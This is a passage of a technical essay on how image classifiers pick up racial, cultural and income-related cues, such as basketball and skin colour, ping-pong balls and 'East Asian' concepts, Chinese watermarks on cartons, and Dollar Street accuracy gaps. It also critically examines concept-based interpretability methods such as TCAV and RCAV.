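Balancing the basketball photographs would not repair the dataset, because they are already balanced. Removing the difference would require either ten white players for every Black player under "basketball", which is the ratio under the other labels, or more Black people in the photographs with those labels.

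Stock and Cisse counted only one label, which isn't enough to tell whether ImageNet resembles the example, but two other papers offer indirect support. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of a newer type of network, notes that several of ImageNet's sports labels frequently include people, and that models often infer a label from the rest of the picture instead of the object. For *FACET* (2023), a different collection of images, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues had annotators rate the skin tone of about 50,000 people from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Annotators could choose several tones for one person, and they chose tone 4 for 54% of the people, tone 9 for 6% and tone 10 for 3%. If ImageNet is similarly skewed, a label in which half the people are Black would stand out.

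### Looking for skin colour inside the network

Two later studies re-examined the basketball label using a method that does not need matched pairs. Researchers collect example photographs of a concept, such as people with darker skin, and find the direction in a layer's activations that best separates them from other photographs, called a concept direction. A widely used measure, TCAV, is the share of a label's photographs for which a small shift in that direction would raise the label's score. An irrelevant concept should have a TCAV of around 0.5.

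In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) applied TCAV to EfficientNet-B3, a later ImageNet classifier. The concept of darker versus lighter skin scored 0.91 for "basketball". This is weaker support for Stock and Cisse than it looks, because the team had also found that TCAV can give high scores to concepts that a model does not use. They had trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with colours that were unrelated to the answer. The network classified every test picture correctly, yet TCAV rated colour as significant in two of its three layers. TCAV counts only whether a shift towards the concept raises the label's score, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.92 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.9.

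Schrouff and colleagues therefore measured the size of the effect. They gradually changed a blank white image into the basketball photograph and calculated how much of the change in the predicted probability lay along each concept's direction. The ball mattered most, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and the jersey. The effect of skin colour was indistinguishable from that of directions trained on shuffled labels. The network also correctly classified a few hand-picked photographs of players from minorities. The team warned that this did not prove the model was unbiased.

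The warning is justified. A simple classifier recognised the skin-colour concept from the network's activations only 75% of the time, compared with about 99% for the ball or the hoop, so the direction may have represented skin colour poorly. An average over 100 ordinary basketball photographs would hide a bias that matters only in doubtful cases. The network was also different from the ResNet-101 of 2017. Still, the best measurement of the effect's size so far showed no effect.

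Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, found TCAV scores for race of 0.46, 0.73 and 0.57 on three older ImageNet networks. Shukla also combined TCAV with LIME into a new score, which is high when the patches that matter for the label also match the concept. This score was between 0.18 and 0.24 for race, and in one network it was nearly as high as for the ball. Shukla took this to confirm the link between race and basketball, but it is hard to agree.

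One of the three TCAV scores is below 0.5, and Shukla acknowledges that overlapping patches show only an association. Shukla built the race concept from photographs of African American faces, so the direction may partly represent faces in general, and many basketball photographs contain faces.

### A thermometer labelled as a gun

In April 2020, Kayser-Bril reported in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* that Google's commercial image-labelling service had returned "gun" for an image of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar image of a light-skinned person. This comparison has the same weakness as the basketball pairs, since the two images could differ in many ways besides skin colour.

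A second comparison avoided most of that. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer received the label "gun", while the same hand with a light overlay received "tool". The thermometer, grip and background stayed the same, so something about the overlay must have changed the label.

The classifier need not have been responding to skin colour as a sign of race. An overlay also changes the contrast between the hand and the object, and it can hide the creases and shadows that make a hand recognisable. Tests with a dark overlay on a light-skinned hand, a green overlay and a dark glove would have helped to separate these possibilities. If the classifier also labelled the gloved hand "gun", the cue would be darkness, which is a surface feature.

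Google called the result "unacceptable" and apologised. It said its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". These findings do not rule out a difference in error rates. If, hypothetically, the service labelled a thermometer as a gun in 5% of photographs with dark hands and 1% of those with light hands, the error would occur across skin tones but be five times as common for dark hands. Detecting such a gap reliably would take roughly 280 photographs for each skin tone. A single edited photograph can show that the edit changes the label, but it cannot provide an estimate of either rate.

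Google also adjusted its confidence scores, and according to Kayser-Bril the service now returns "gun" only when its confidence score is very high. This should reduce false alarms for everyone, but it does not remove any link there may have been between skin colour and guns, because a higher threshold does not change the underlying scores.

Kayser-Bril later used overlays to darken the skin of cartoon characters. In most cases, this was enough for Google's service to label the character an animal, though the article does not say how many characters he tested. Editing several characters gives better evidence than editing one image of a hand, but the labels may have changed because brown drawings look more like drawings of furry animals.

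An image classifier can have this problem without a variable for skin tone, as ResNet-101 did, because the pixels it receives include skin tone and all the correlated cues that Meister and colleagues measured. Some companies still argue that their systems cannot have it. A spokesperson for BriefCam, which supplies video analysis to police forces, told Kayser-Bril that its software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable (*Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*).

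### Tests on larger sets of photographs

No one seems to have repeated the thermometer test systematically. The closest later work is on vision-language models. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used parallel images showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in the same situation. One set showed a person who might be about to play baseball or to commit violence. Only one model, mPLUG-Owl, consistently described the scene as threatening, and it did so for all four people. Its descriptions mentioned gang violence only for the Black man, and included a nonexistent handgun in his picture and a nonexistent knife in the white woman's. This evidence is suggestive, but it again comes from one scene with one image per group.

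In 2025, a gun detection system at a Baltimore high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and police handcuffed and searched him, according to OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025). We cannot tell from a single incident whether the student's skin colour played any part.

For FACET, a larger test, Gustafson and colleagues labelled people in 32,000 photographs with one of 52 roles and compared how often a model recognises the same role in different groups. CLIP recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when annotators perceived them as having more stereotypically female attributes. If Stock and Cisse's account is right, a biased classifier should recognise dark-skinned basketball players more often than light-skinned ones. "Basketball player" is one of FACET's roles, so the same comparison by skin tone could test this.

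Such a comparison measures rates well but does not isolate the cause, because the people differ in more than skin tone. Gustafson and colleagues tested how well a standard detector located people, counting only boxes that fitted closely. It found 85.0% of people with the lightest skin and 80.4% of those with the darkest. The gap depended on hair. Among bald people, the detector found 87.8% of those with lighter skin and 77.5% of those with darker skin. Among people with straight hair, it found slightly more of those with darker skin (85.6%) than of those with lighter skin (84.8%).

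## Ping-pong balls and the concept "East Asian"

Stock and Cisse also mentioned that pictures of "Asians dressed in red" were misclassified as "ping-pong ball", but they did not report how often this happened, how many pictures they tried, or what else the pictures showed.

The remark combines two possible cues, the people and their red clothing. The setting may be a third, since a sports hall or a table could also suggest the label. A ping-pong ball is small and plain, so training rewards a network for using whatever surrounds it. If many of the training photographs showed Chinese players in red shirts, the network could have learned to treat red cloth, a surface feature, as evidence for the label. It could also have linked faces and hair to the label, either directly or through a representation of China. Pictures of Asian people in blue and of other people in red would have helped to separate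 these possibilities, but Stock and Cisse report neither.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) were the next to study the label, this time by looking inside a network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Schrouff and colleagues later applied to basketball.

### How TCAV works

The concept in TCAV can be anything the researcher chooses, such as stripes, and need not be one of the network's labels. The procedure has five steps:

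1. The researcher collects photographs that show the concept and a second set of random photographs.
2. The network processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations f_l(x) of each photograph x in one layer l. In a convolutional network, this means joining the activations for all regions of the photograph into one long list.
3. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. It looks for a vector v and a constant b such that v · f_l(x) + b is positive for concept images and negative for random ones. Scaled to length 1, v is the concept activation vector. It stands at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept images.
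4. For each photograph x with the label k, the researcher calculates how fast the logit rises as the activations move along v. If h_{l,k} is the part of the network that turns the activations of layer l into the logit of k, this directional derivative is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + εv) − h_{l,k}(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) · v

5. The TCAV score is the share of the label's photographs for which S(x) is positive:

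TCAV = (number of photographs of k with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs of k)

The activation atlas multiplies the gradient from the fourth step by the activations that a photograph produced. TCAV instead multiplies that gradient by the concept's direction, to estimate what would happen if the photograph contained a little more of the concept.

Any two sets of photographs produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. With n runs, an average score m and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

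t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n)

They discard a concept if the difference is not statistically significant, after a correction for testing more than one hypothesis.

Researchers can also replace the random photographs with images of related concepts. For example, if the directions for brown hair and black hair both come from comparisons with random photographs, they are likely to be similar, because both will partly represent hair. Training the classifier to distinguish brown hair from black hair gives a direction for the difference. Kim and colleagues call this relative TCAV and used it for their main results.

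### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the classifier finds v = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −2.5. A concept image with activations (4, 3) scores 3.2 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 2.5, on the concept side of the boundary. A random image with activations (1, 1) scores −1.1, on the other side.

Now take four photographs of ping-pong balls. The gradient shows how much the "ping-pong ball" logit rises per unit of each activation.

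| Photograph | Gradient | S(x) = gradient · v |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.52 |
| B | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.18 |
| C | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.02 |
| D | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.26 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photograph C counts as much as photograph A, although the concept's effect on A is 26 times as large.

### Ping-pong balls, aprons, zebras and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, the network in the noodle test) and to a later version, Inception V3. Some results were as expected. Red mattered for "fire engine", Siberian huskies mattered for "dogsled", and stripes were the most important texture for "zebra". Dots also scored high for "zebra" in one layer, but that result was not statistically significant.

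For "dumbbell", the team collected only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that arms, a spurious cue but hardly a cultural one, were more important than the other concepts. This agrees with an earlier visualisation of what a network had learned about dumbbells, which included an arm holding one.

Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron" and that a race concept was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball". In the text, they refer to the race concept only as "a particular race", but they present the result as quantitative confirmation of what Stock and Cisse had found. They plot the scores in a chart and do not discuss their size.

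The ping-pong result is more informative than the original remark. Relative TCAV compares related concepts, so a race direction built by comparing groups of people should not simply represent the presence of a person. Something that distinguishes the photographs of East Asian people from the others pushes the network towards "ping-pong ball". But Kim and colleagues do not discuss scores for red clothing or sports halls, so the result does not show which cue is responsible.

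TCAV also measures something slightly different from what Stock and Cisse described. It tests whether a small shift toward the concept would further raise the "ping-pong ball" logit for photographs correctly labeled "ping-pong ball". Stock and Cisse described photographs that received the label because of the people in them and what they wore. A network could be sensitive to the concept in correctly labeled photographs without making the error that Stock and Cisse described.

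### Why the race concept matters more in later layers

The race concept affected "ping-pong ball" more strongly in layers closer to the output, whereas stripes affected "zebra" in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues also found that linear classifiers recognised colours accurately throughout the network but recognised people and objects better in later layers. This suggests that the race direction represents something complex, which the network assembles from simpler features. If it represented only redness, it would probably also affect the classification in early layers, so the pattern is weak evidence against red cloth as the whole explanation.

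However, part of the pattern may come from how TCAV calculates its scores. At the layer just before the logits, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same set of weights, w_c, for every photograph. S(x) is then also the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1, however small S(x) is. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found that the scores in their own variant of TCAV moved steadily away from the neutral value in layers closer to the output. They attribute this to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. A race concept could show the same rise even if its effect is tiny.

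This does not explain why stripes matter in early layers for "zebra", but they do not always matter that early. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a ResNet-50, stripes had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer but no clear effect in earlier ones. Linear classifiers recognised stripes with more than 96% accuracy in all the layers tested, so the earlier layers already contained the information. Even a simple texture can therefore have a late effect, so a late effect does not show that a concept is abstract.

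Nicolson and colleagues also measured how consistent the direction of an effect is across layers. Their score is 1 if the direction is the same in every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly split. For 16 concepts and six labels in the ResNet-50, the average was 0.87, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower. They recommend testing several layers, since each may represent a different aspect of the concept.

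None of this shows that the classifier infers the label from a concept of East Asian culture. The race direction came from photographs of people, so it may represent their appearance without representing East Asia. It could also overlap with a late-layer feature for something close to the label, such as players at a table. The evidence would be stronger if images of Chinese shop signs or temples, with no people in view, activated the same direction and raised the same logit. CLIP has neurons that respond to particular countries, but it learned from captions and GoogLeNet did not, so GoogLeNet may not have similar neurons.

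### A controlled test with captions

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom of each picture. In one version, the caption always matched the picture. In others, a random word replaced the correct one in some of the pictures, such as 30%. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions.

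A network could solve this task using the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If it still did well, it must have been using the object. On this test, all four networks relied mainly on the object to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption and others more on the object.

The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The score of the object concept was high for cabs in every network. For cucumbers, both this score and the accuracy on pictures without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

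Kim and colleagues then tested saliency maps, a common alternative that highlights the pixels to which a label's score is most sensitive. They recruited 50 people online and showed each one pictures and maps from one of two networks, trained with captions that were either all correct or all random. Each person completed six tasks, covering three labels and two types of map, and rated how important the object and the caption were.

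The maps led people to the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 300 judgments, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs in the network with reliable captions, people rated the caption as more important than the cab, although the network relied mostly on the cab.

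This is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two cues a network uses, and that a map highlighting a player's shirt would be a poor basis for conclusions about "ping-pong ball". But the comparison favours TCAV somewhat, because the researchers read its scores directly, whereas untrained people had to interpret the maps. The case was also easy, because the caption and the object occupied different parts of the picture, and the team could build the caption concept from captions alone by scrambling all the other pixels. Ethnicity is harder to isolate because a photograph can't show it separately from the person's face, hair and clothes.

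### What a direction for "East Asian" contains

A concept direction represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of photographs, which may not match the label the researcher gives it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a short review by appliedAI TransferLab that shares the original paper's title, points out that a direction for "male" may represent "human with suit" if the researcher chooses the counterexamples carelessly. A direction for "East Asian" could similarly represent black hair, red shirts or the backgrounds of the photographs.

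Kim and colleagues give an example of this, although they offer it as a sign that the directions make sense. They built a direction for "CEO" and ranked photographs of stripes by their similarity to it. The top three all showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits, so a direction meant to represent a kind of person had picked up the pattern of their clothes.

Nicolson and colleagues show how such a mixture distorts the TCAV score. They generated pictures of simple shapes in different colours and textures, so they knew what each label depended on. For the label "striped triangle", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers when every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. When they changed the dataset so that only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high.

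The network almost certainly did not need red to recognise striped triangles. It correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained them, and triangles could still have other colours. The direction for red had become more similar to the direction for triangles. Likewise, if most of the East Asian people in a training set were table-tennis players, a direction for "East Asian" could score high because it partly represents table tennis.

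Relative TCAV can partly solve this problem. The researcher could compare East Asian people in red shirts at a table with other people in red shirts at a table, so that the shirts and the table no longer distinguish the two sets. Kim and colleagues took their concept photographs from public collections and a search engine, and do not report matching them in this way. Research on gender cues in photographs suggests that even careful matching would leave smaller differences.

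As a second precaution, Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between the directions for related concepts. If the directions for "East Asian" and "red clothing" are nearly the same, a high score for one cannot be separated from a high score for the other. They also found that directions for mutually exclusive concepts tend to point away from each other, so a direction for red partly means "not blue" and "not green".

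The choice of counterexamples affects whether there is a usable direction. A TCAV score means little if the linear classifier behind it can barely recognise the concept. Nicolson and colleagues built directions for features that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks, in a network that detects skin cancer. The linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time with random images as counterexamples, and 60–75% of the time with images in which experts had marked the feature as absent.

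### Sensitivity is not use

A derivative can be positive even if real photographs don't differ along the concept's direction, or differ too little to affect the label. This is how colour could score high in Schrouff and colleagues' test with bars.

Pfau and colleagues tested this on microscope images of lymph nodes. They increased the contrast of the cancerous tissue so that a network could learn to use contrast as a cue. They then changed only the contrast of each test image, by 3%, and recorded how much the prediction changed. This gave them the true effect of contrast on each prediction.

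They compared this effect with TCAV's derivatives and with their own method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). RCAV takes an actual step along the concept's direction and runs the rest of the network again:

s(x) = p_k(f_l(x) + αv) − p_k(f_l(x))

Here p_k is the probability of label k and α is the step size, which the team set to 10. RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more affected by contrast 92% of the time. TCAV was correct 45% of the time in an early layer, slightly below chance, but 68–70% of the time in three later layers.

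Kim and colleagues could reply that they designed TCAV for whole labels, not individual photographs, and that its scores did track what the networks used in the caption experiment. This is a fair defence of the method, but only a similar test could show that it holds for race and ping-pong balls. That would mean changing the apparent ethnicity of the people in a photograph, leaving everything else as it was, and measuring the logit. For basketball, measuring the size of the effect made the apparent influence of skin colour disappear, and the same could happen here.

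### False positives

A method that rates every concept as important would also have rated "East Asian" as important for "ping-pong ball". Pfau and colleagues therefore tested TCAV on GoogLeNet using concepts and classes that should be unrelated, pairing colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". TCAV showed a significant effect in 100% of cases. RCAV did so in 5% and 13% of cases, and in none after correction for multiple tests.

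The main problem is the t-test. Suppose the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of their average is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045. An average of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5, and so highly significant, even though it is almost neutral. Directions that represent nothing can easily produce an average that far from 0.5.

Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle which images count as examples of the concept, build a direction from the shuffled sets, and calculate its score. After repeating this many times, they check how often a shuffled direction scores at least as far from neutral as the real one. If this happens often, the real score is no evidence of an effect.

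They also tried each method with each test. The table shows how often textures appeared to matter for "great white shark", before the correction for multiple tests:

| Test | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The permutation test helps both methods, but TCAV still has a false positive rate of 60%, so its measure of sensitivity is also part of the problem. However, nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it identifies sharks. Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs because a connection seemed unlikely.

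The t-test has some use, since it removed the result for dots and zebras. But the "ping-pong ball" finding comes from the same network and passed the same kind of test that failed on these control pairs, so its statistical significance adds very little evidence.

### Variation with the random photographs

Two researchers who use the same concept images but different random photographs will get slightly different directions. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the direction is inversely proportional to the number of random photographs, so using ten times as many reduces the variance to about a tenth.

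The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, soon levelled off as N increased in experiments with images, text and tables of data. This is probably because some photographs have a derivative close to zero, and a small change in direction can flip its sign. In the worked example, changing v from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.86, 0.51) moves the direction by only about six degrees, but it changes the derivative of photograph C from 0.02 to −0.02, which lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.5.

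The remedy is to average the scores from several runs with separate sets of random photographs. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a moderate number of photographs over one run with a large number. Since Kim and colleagues typically used 500 runs, random variation is unlikely to explain the ping-pong result. But more runs would not fix a confounded concept, because red shirts in the concept images would affect every run.

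### Directions that miss the concept

Even with good photographs, the linear classifier may find the wrong direction, because it is trained to separate the two sets rather than to describe how they differ. Suppose that the concept raises only the first of two activations, while brighter lighting raises both equally. The true direction of the concept is (1, 0). But subtracting the second activation from the first cancels out the lighting and separates the sets better, so the classifier finds a direction close to (1, −1).

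Suppose the logit falls by 1 for each unit of the second activation and does not depend on the first. The concept has no effect on the logit, since (0, −1) · (1, 0) = 0. But the derivative along the classifier's direction is (0, −1) · (1, −1) = 1. This is positive for every photograph, so an irrelevant concept gets the highest possible TCAV score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, constructed a similar two-dimensional example, in which the measured sensitivity to an irrelevant concept depended on the direction of the unrelated variation. They propose a simpler way of finding the concept's direction, which is to subtract the average activations of the images without the concept from those of the images with it:

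v = mean of f_l(x) with the concept − mean of f_l(x) without it

To test this, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The change in activations within each pair gave them the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a standard network, and on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector. The classifier was better at detecting whether an image contained the concept, as expected, because it was trained to do that.

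The team also generated pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wings or the beak, determined the label. A network that had learned the task had to use that part, so the part's TCAV score should have been as far from 0.5 as possible. The paper charts the scores for three networks. The difference of averages produced such a score in all three, while the classifiers' directions did so in only one.

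The new method corrects for unrelated variation, but not for cues that accompany the concept. Suppose that red clothing appears in 60% of the photographs of East Asian people and in 10% of the others, and that it always changes the activations by r. The difference of averages then contains 0.5r, however many photographs the researcher collects. A linear classifier, by contrast, could in principle give the clothing little weight if other features separated the two groups better. Pahde and colleagues list separating correlated concepts as a problem for future research.

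## Cartons, brides and other cues that come from how a dataset was collected

A researcher who collects photographs of East Asian people may unintentionally choose many that show red shirts. People who assemble training sets face the same problem on a much larger scale. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) that this problem had made Chinese writing a cue for "carton", the label for a cardboard box, in ImageNet.

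### Chinese watermarks on cardboard boxes

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a person to contact there. Li and colleagues suspect that such pictures were already common on the web, where ImageNet's organisers searched for photographs. Factories presumably added the watermarks to their product pictures, but the team did not trace individual photographs.

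None of the validation photographs for "carton" has the watermark. A standard ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all labels. This low score on an ordinary test was a hint of the shortcut, although low scores can have many causes.

To measure the effect, the team built a test set, ImageNet-W, by writing the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in translucent white across the centre of every validation photograph. If a network uses the watermark as evidence for "carton", its accuracy on cartons should rise, whereas a watermark that only obscures the image should lower accuracy on cartons as it does on everything else. The table shows the change in percentage points for some of the 19 models in the team's main comparison.

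| Model | Training data | All labels | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE (ViT-H/14) | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI's image-text pairs | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | LAION-2B | −3.6 | +16 |
| Average of all 19 | | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The loss in accuracy across all labels overstates the link between the watermark and cartons. The probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points on average across all the photographs, so much of its loss in accuracy must have another cause, such as the watermark hiding part of the object. For OpenAI's CLIP, the average rise was 0.01 points. The gains in accuracy on cartons are more direct evidence, but ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per label, so CLIP's 12-point gain amounts to six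 photographs. Still, all 19 models improved on cartons, and it is hard to see why covering part of a box would help unless the models linked the watermark with cartons.

Training on more data did not remove the watermark cue. The two-billion-pair version of LAION, a collection of image-text pairs from the web, is more than a thousand times as large as ImageNet, and Li and colleagues found cartons with watermarks there too.

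One could describe this error as a belief that cardboard boxes come from China. The source of the photographs explains it without any such belief, because the network only had to learn that pale, dense strokes often accompany the label. Further tests on ResNet-50 with other watermarks support this:

| Watermark | Change on cartons |
|---|---|
| "Shortcut" in Chinese, three times | +40 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean, twice | +34 |
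| The numbers one to six in Chinese | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | +18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | +8 |
| The letters a to l | +4 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | +4 |

The Chinese numbers had less effect than the Korean word, by six photographs, although they should have had more if the network had recognised the writing as Chinese. The team attributes this to the simple shapes of the number characters, which look less like the original watermarks. This is evidence that the network was responding to a surface feature. However, the three East Asian languages all had more effect than English or Arabic, so a representation of East Asian writing might also contribute. Testing a pattern of dense strokes that is not writing would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the team did not report such a test.

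The carton case also shows a weakness in using a Chinese shop sign to test whether a network makes inferences through a culture. The strokes on the sign would probably raise this network's "carton" score whether or not the network represents China. An image of a Chinese temple without lettering would be a safer choice.

### Grooms in chain mail

Datasets also differ in which countries they cover. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated where the photographs in ImageNet and Open Images were taken. Of the ImageNet photographs they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Open Images had a smaller share from the United States (32%), but still only 1% from China and 2% from India. If India's share of the photographs labelled "groom" matched its share of ImageNet overall, at most 27 of that label's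 training photographs would come from India.

The team asked crowd workers in Hyderabad to find pictures on the internet that matched certain labels and showed a community the workers identified with. Two classifiers, one trained on each collection, gave the grooms in these pictures a much lower score for the correct label than the grooms in the standard test sets. In a second test, which used web photographs from 15 countries, most American grooms received high scores, while the scores of Ethiopian and Pakistani grooms varied widely. The real gap may be larger, because search engines or image classifiers had helped to select the pictures in both tests and may have removed the ones that are hardest to recognise.

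The ImageNet classifier often labelled the grooms from Hyderabad "chain mail", a kind of armour. Hardly anyone stereotypes Indian grooms as wearing armour, so a more likely explanation is that embroidery or metallic thread looks like rows of metal rings. Shankar and colleagues did find that saliency maps highlighted the groom's face rather than his clothes in every case they examined. But such maps misled people in the caption experiment with cabs and cucumbers, and the team did not test the explanation by swapping the clothes or the faces.

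Another example sounds more like a stereotype. Zou and Schiebinger (2018) wrote in *Design AI so that it's fair* that algorithms label an American bride in white "bride", "dress", "woman" and "wedding", but a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". If most of the elaborate red and gold clothing in a training set appears on a stage, a classifier could learn the last two labels from the clothes alone.

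The example is also hard to trace. Zou and Schiebinger credit it to Shankar and colleagues, whose text describes grooms and lists different wrong labels, such as "academic gown" and "vestment". Zou and Schiebinger partly blame ImageNet's lack of diversity, but the labels in their example include "woman", which is not among ImageNet's 1,000 standard labels, so a standard ImageNet classifier cannot have produced them. Unless the system is identified, no one can check which training photographs were responsible.

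### Household goods and income

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, labelled with each household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used it to test five commercial services and a ResNet-101. The version used in the study covered 117 kinds of object in 264 homes in 54 countries. Annotators judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the object.

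All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All the annotators lived in the United States, which may have affected their judgments, but the researchers thought the effect was very small.

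In one example, all six systems labelled soap from a home in Nepal as food. IBM's service also returned "turmeric". A yellowish bar of soap would be enough to explain that label, without a stereotype about South Asian cooking. For soap in a British home, the labels included "sink", "bathroom accessory" and "soap dispenser".

DeVries and colleagues suggest that objects in poorer homes look different from those in the training data or appear in different surroundings, as a toothbrush does in a home without a bathroom. They also point out that most image collections began with English words. An English search for "wedding" returns different pictures from a search for the Hindi word, so a classifier can miss a common type of wedding even if its training set has plenty of wedding pictures.

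Some of the errors come from the test's own labels. Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its function, so pots that keep food cool appear under "refrigerator". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a larger version of the dataset, with 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, and found that on average 38% of the photographs under a topic showed something other than the named object. One photograph from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, so a classifier that correctly answered "charcoal" would be marked wrong.

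The 38% figure is uncertain because the team used AI models, which may also fail on unfamiliar objects, both to name the objects and to count the mismatches. But the labels clearly matter. When Nwatu and colleagues described the objects by their function, the gap in CLIP's performance between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points.

The team also chose 100 objects that were rare in its new labels, such as a calabash, and looked for them in the label lists of well-known datasets. ImageNet had 8, Open Images had 61, and GeoDE, a collection designed for geographic diversity, had none. A classifier with a fixed label list cannot correctly label an object missing from it, however many photographs it was trained on.

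### Recent measurements of the gap

The gap has narrowed in some comparisons but has not closed. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a 23% drop in performance from the highest to the lowest income group for an image model with seven billion parameters. The model performed similarly for medium-income and high-income households. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was just over 14%, down from more than 17% for the previous version, DINOv2.

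Better models do not necessarily reduce the gap. *STAMP* (2026) compares many models on 1,600 photographs from Dollar Street. The models its method rated highest were more accurate for every income group, but their accuracy rose by more percentage points for richer households. If, for example, accuracy rose by a tenth in both groups, from 80% to 88% and from 60% to 66%, the gap would grow from 20 to 22 points. Incomes in this sample ranged from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it did not include the poorest homes that DeVries and colleagues had studied.

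How large the problem appears also depends on the test. In one set of results in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the largest model had error rates of 47% to 50% on Dollar Street but 5% to 6% on GeoDE. GeoDE has 40 labels, and Dollar Street has many more, some of them doubtful.

### Rare in training or stereotyped

None of these gaps shows that a model has learned a stereotype. A classifier may fail on a clay stove simply because its training data included few of them. If so, it should mislabel the stove as whatever looks most similar in the training data, and it should still recognise an ordinary gas stove in the same kitchen. If the classifier instead infers labels from a representation of a culture, its label for the same stove should change when only the setting changes.

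The errors with soap and chain mail fit the first pattern. The toothbrush outside a bathroom differs slightly because the object may look familiar while a spurious cue is missing, as with the cow on the beach. But studies of geographic gaps count errors without swapping the object or the setting, so they cannot rule out inference through a culture either.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) describes how annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same object. They recorded differences such as an unusual pose, size or style, or something covering part of the object. Researchers can use these records to check whether a gap between countries remains among photographs that differ from the typical ones in the same way. If it disappears, unusual appearance probably explains the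 gap.

### Breaking a label into its components

No one would have thought to test a classifier for carton factories' watermarks. Several methods search for such cues without a prior suspicion. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, start with the network's final layer, where the logit z_c is a weighted sum of activations. For each training photograph x with the label c, they multiply every activation by its weight:

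u(x) = w_c ∘ h(x)

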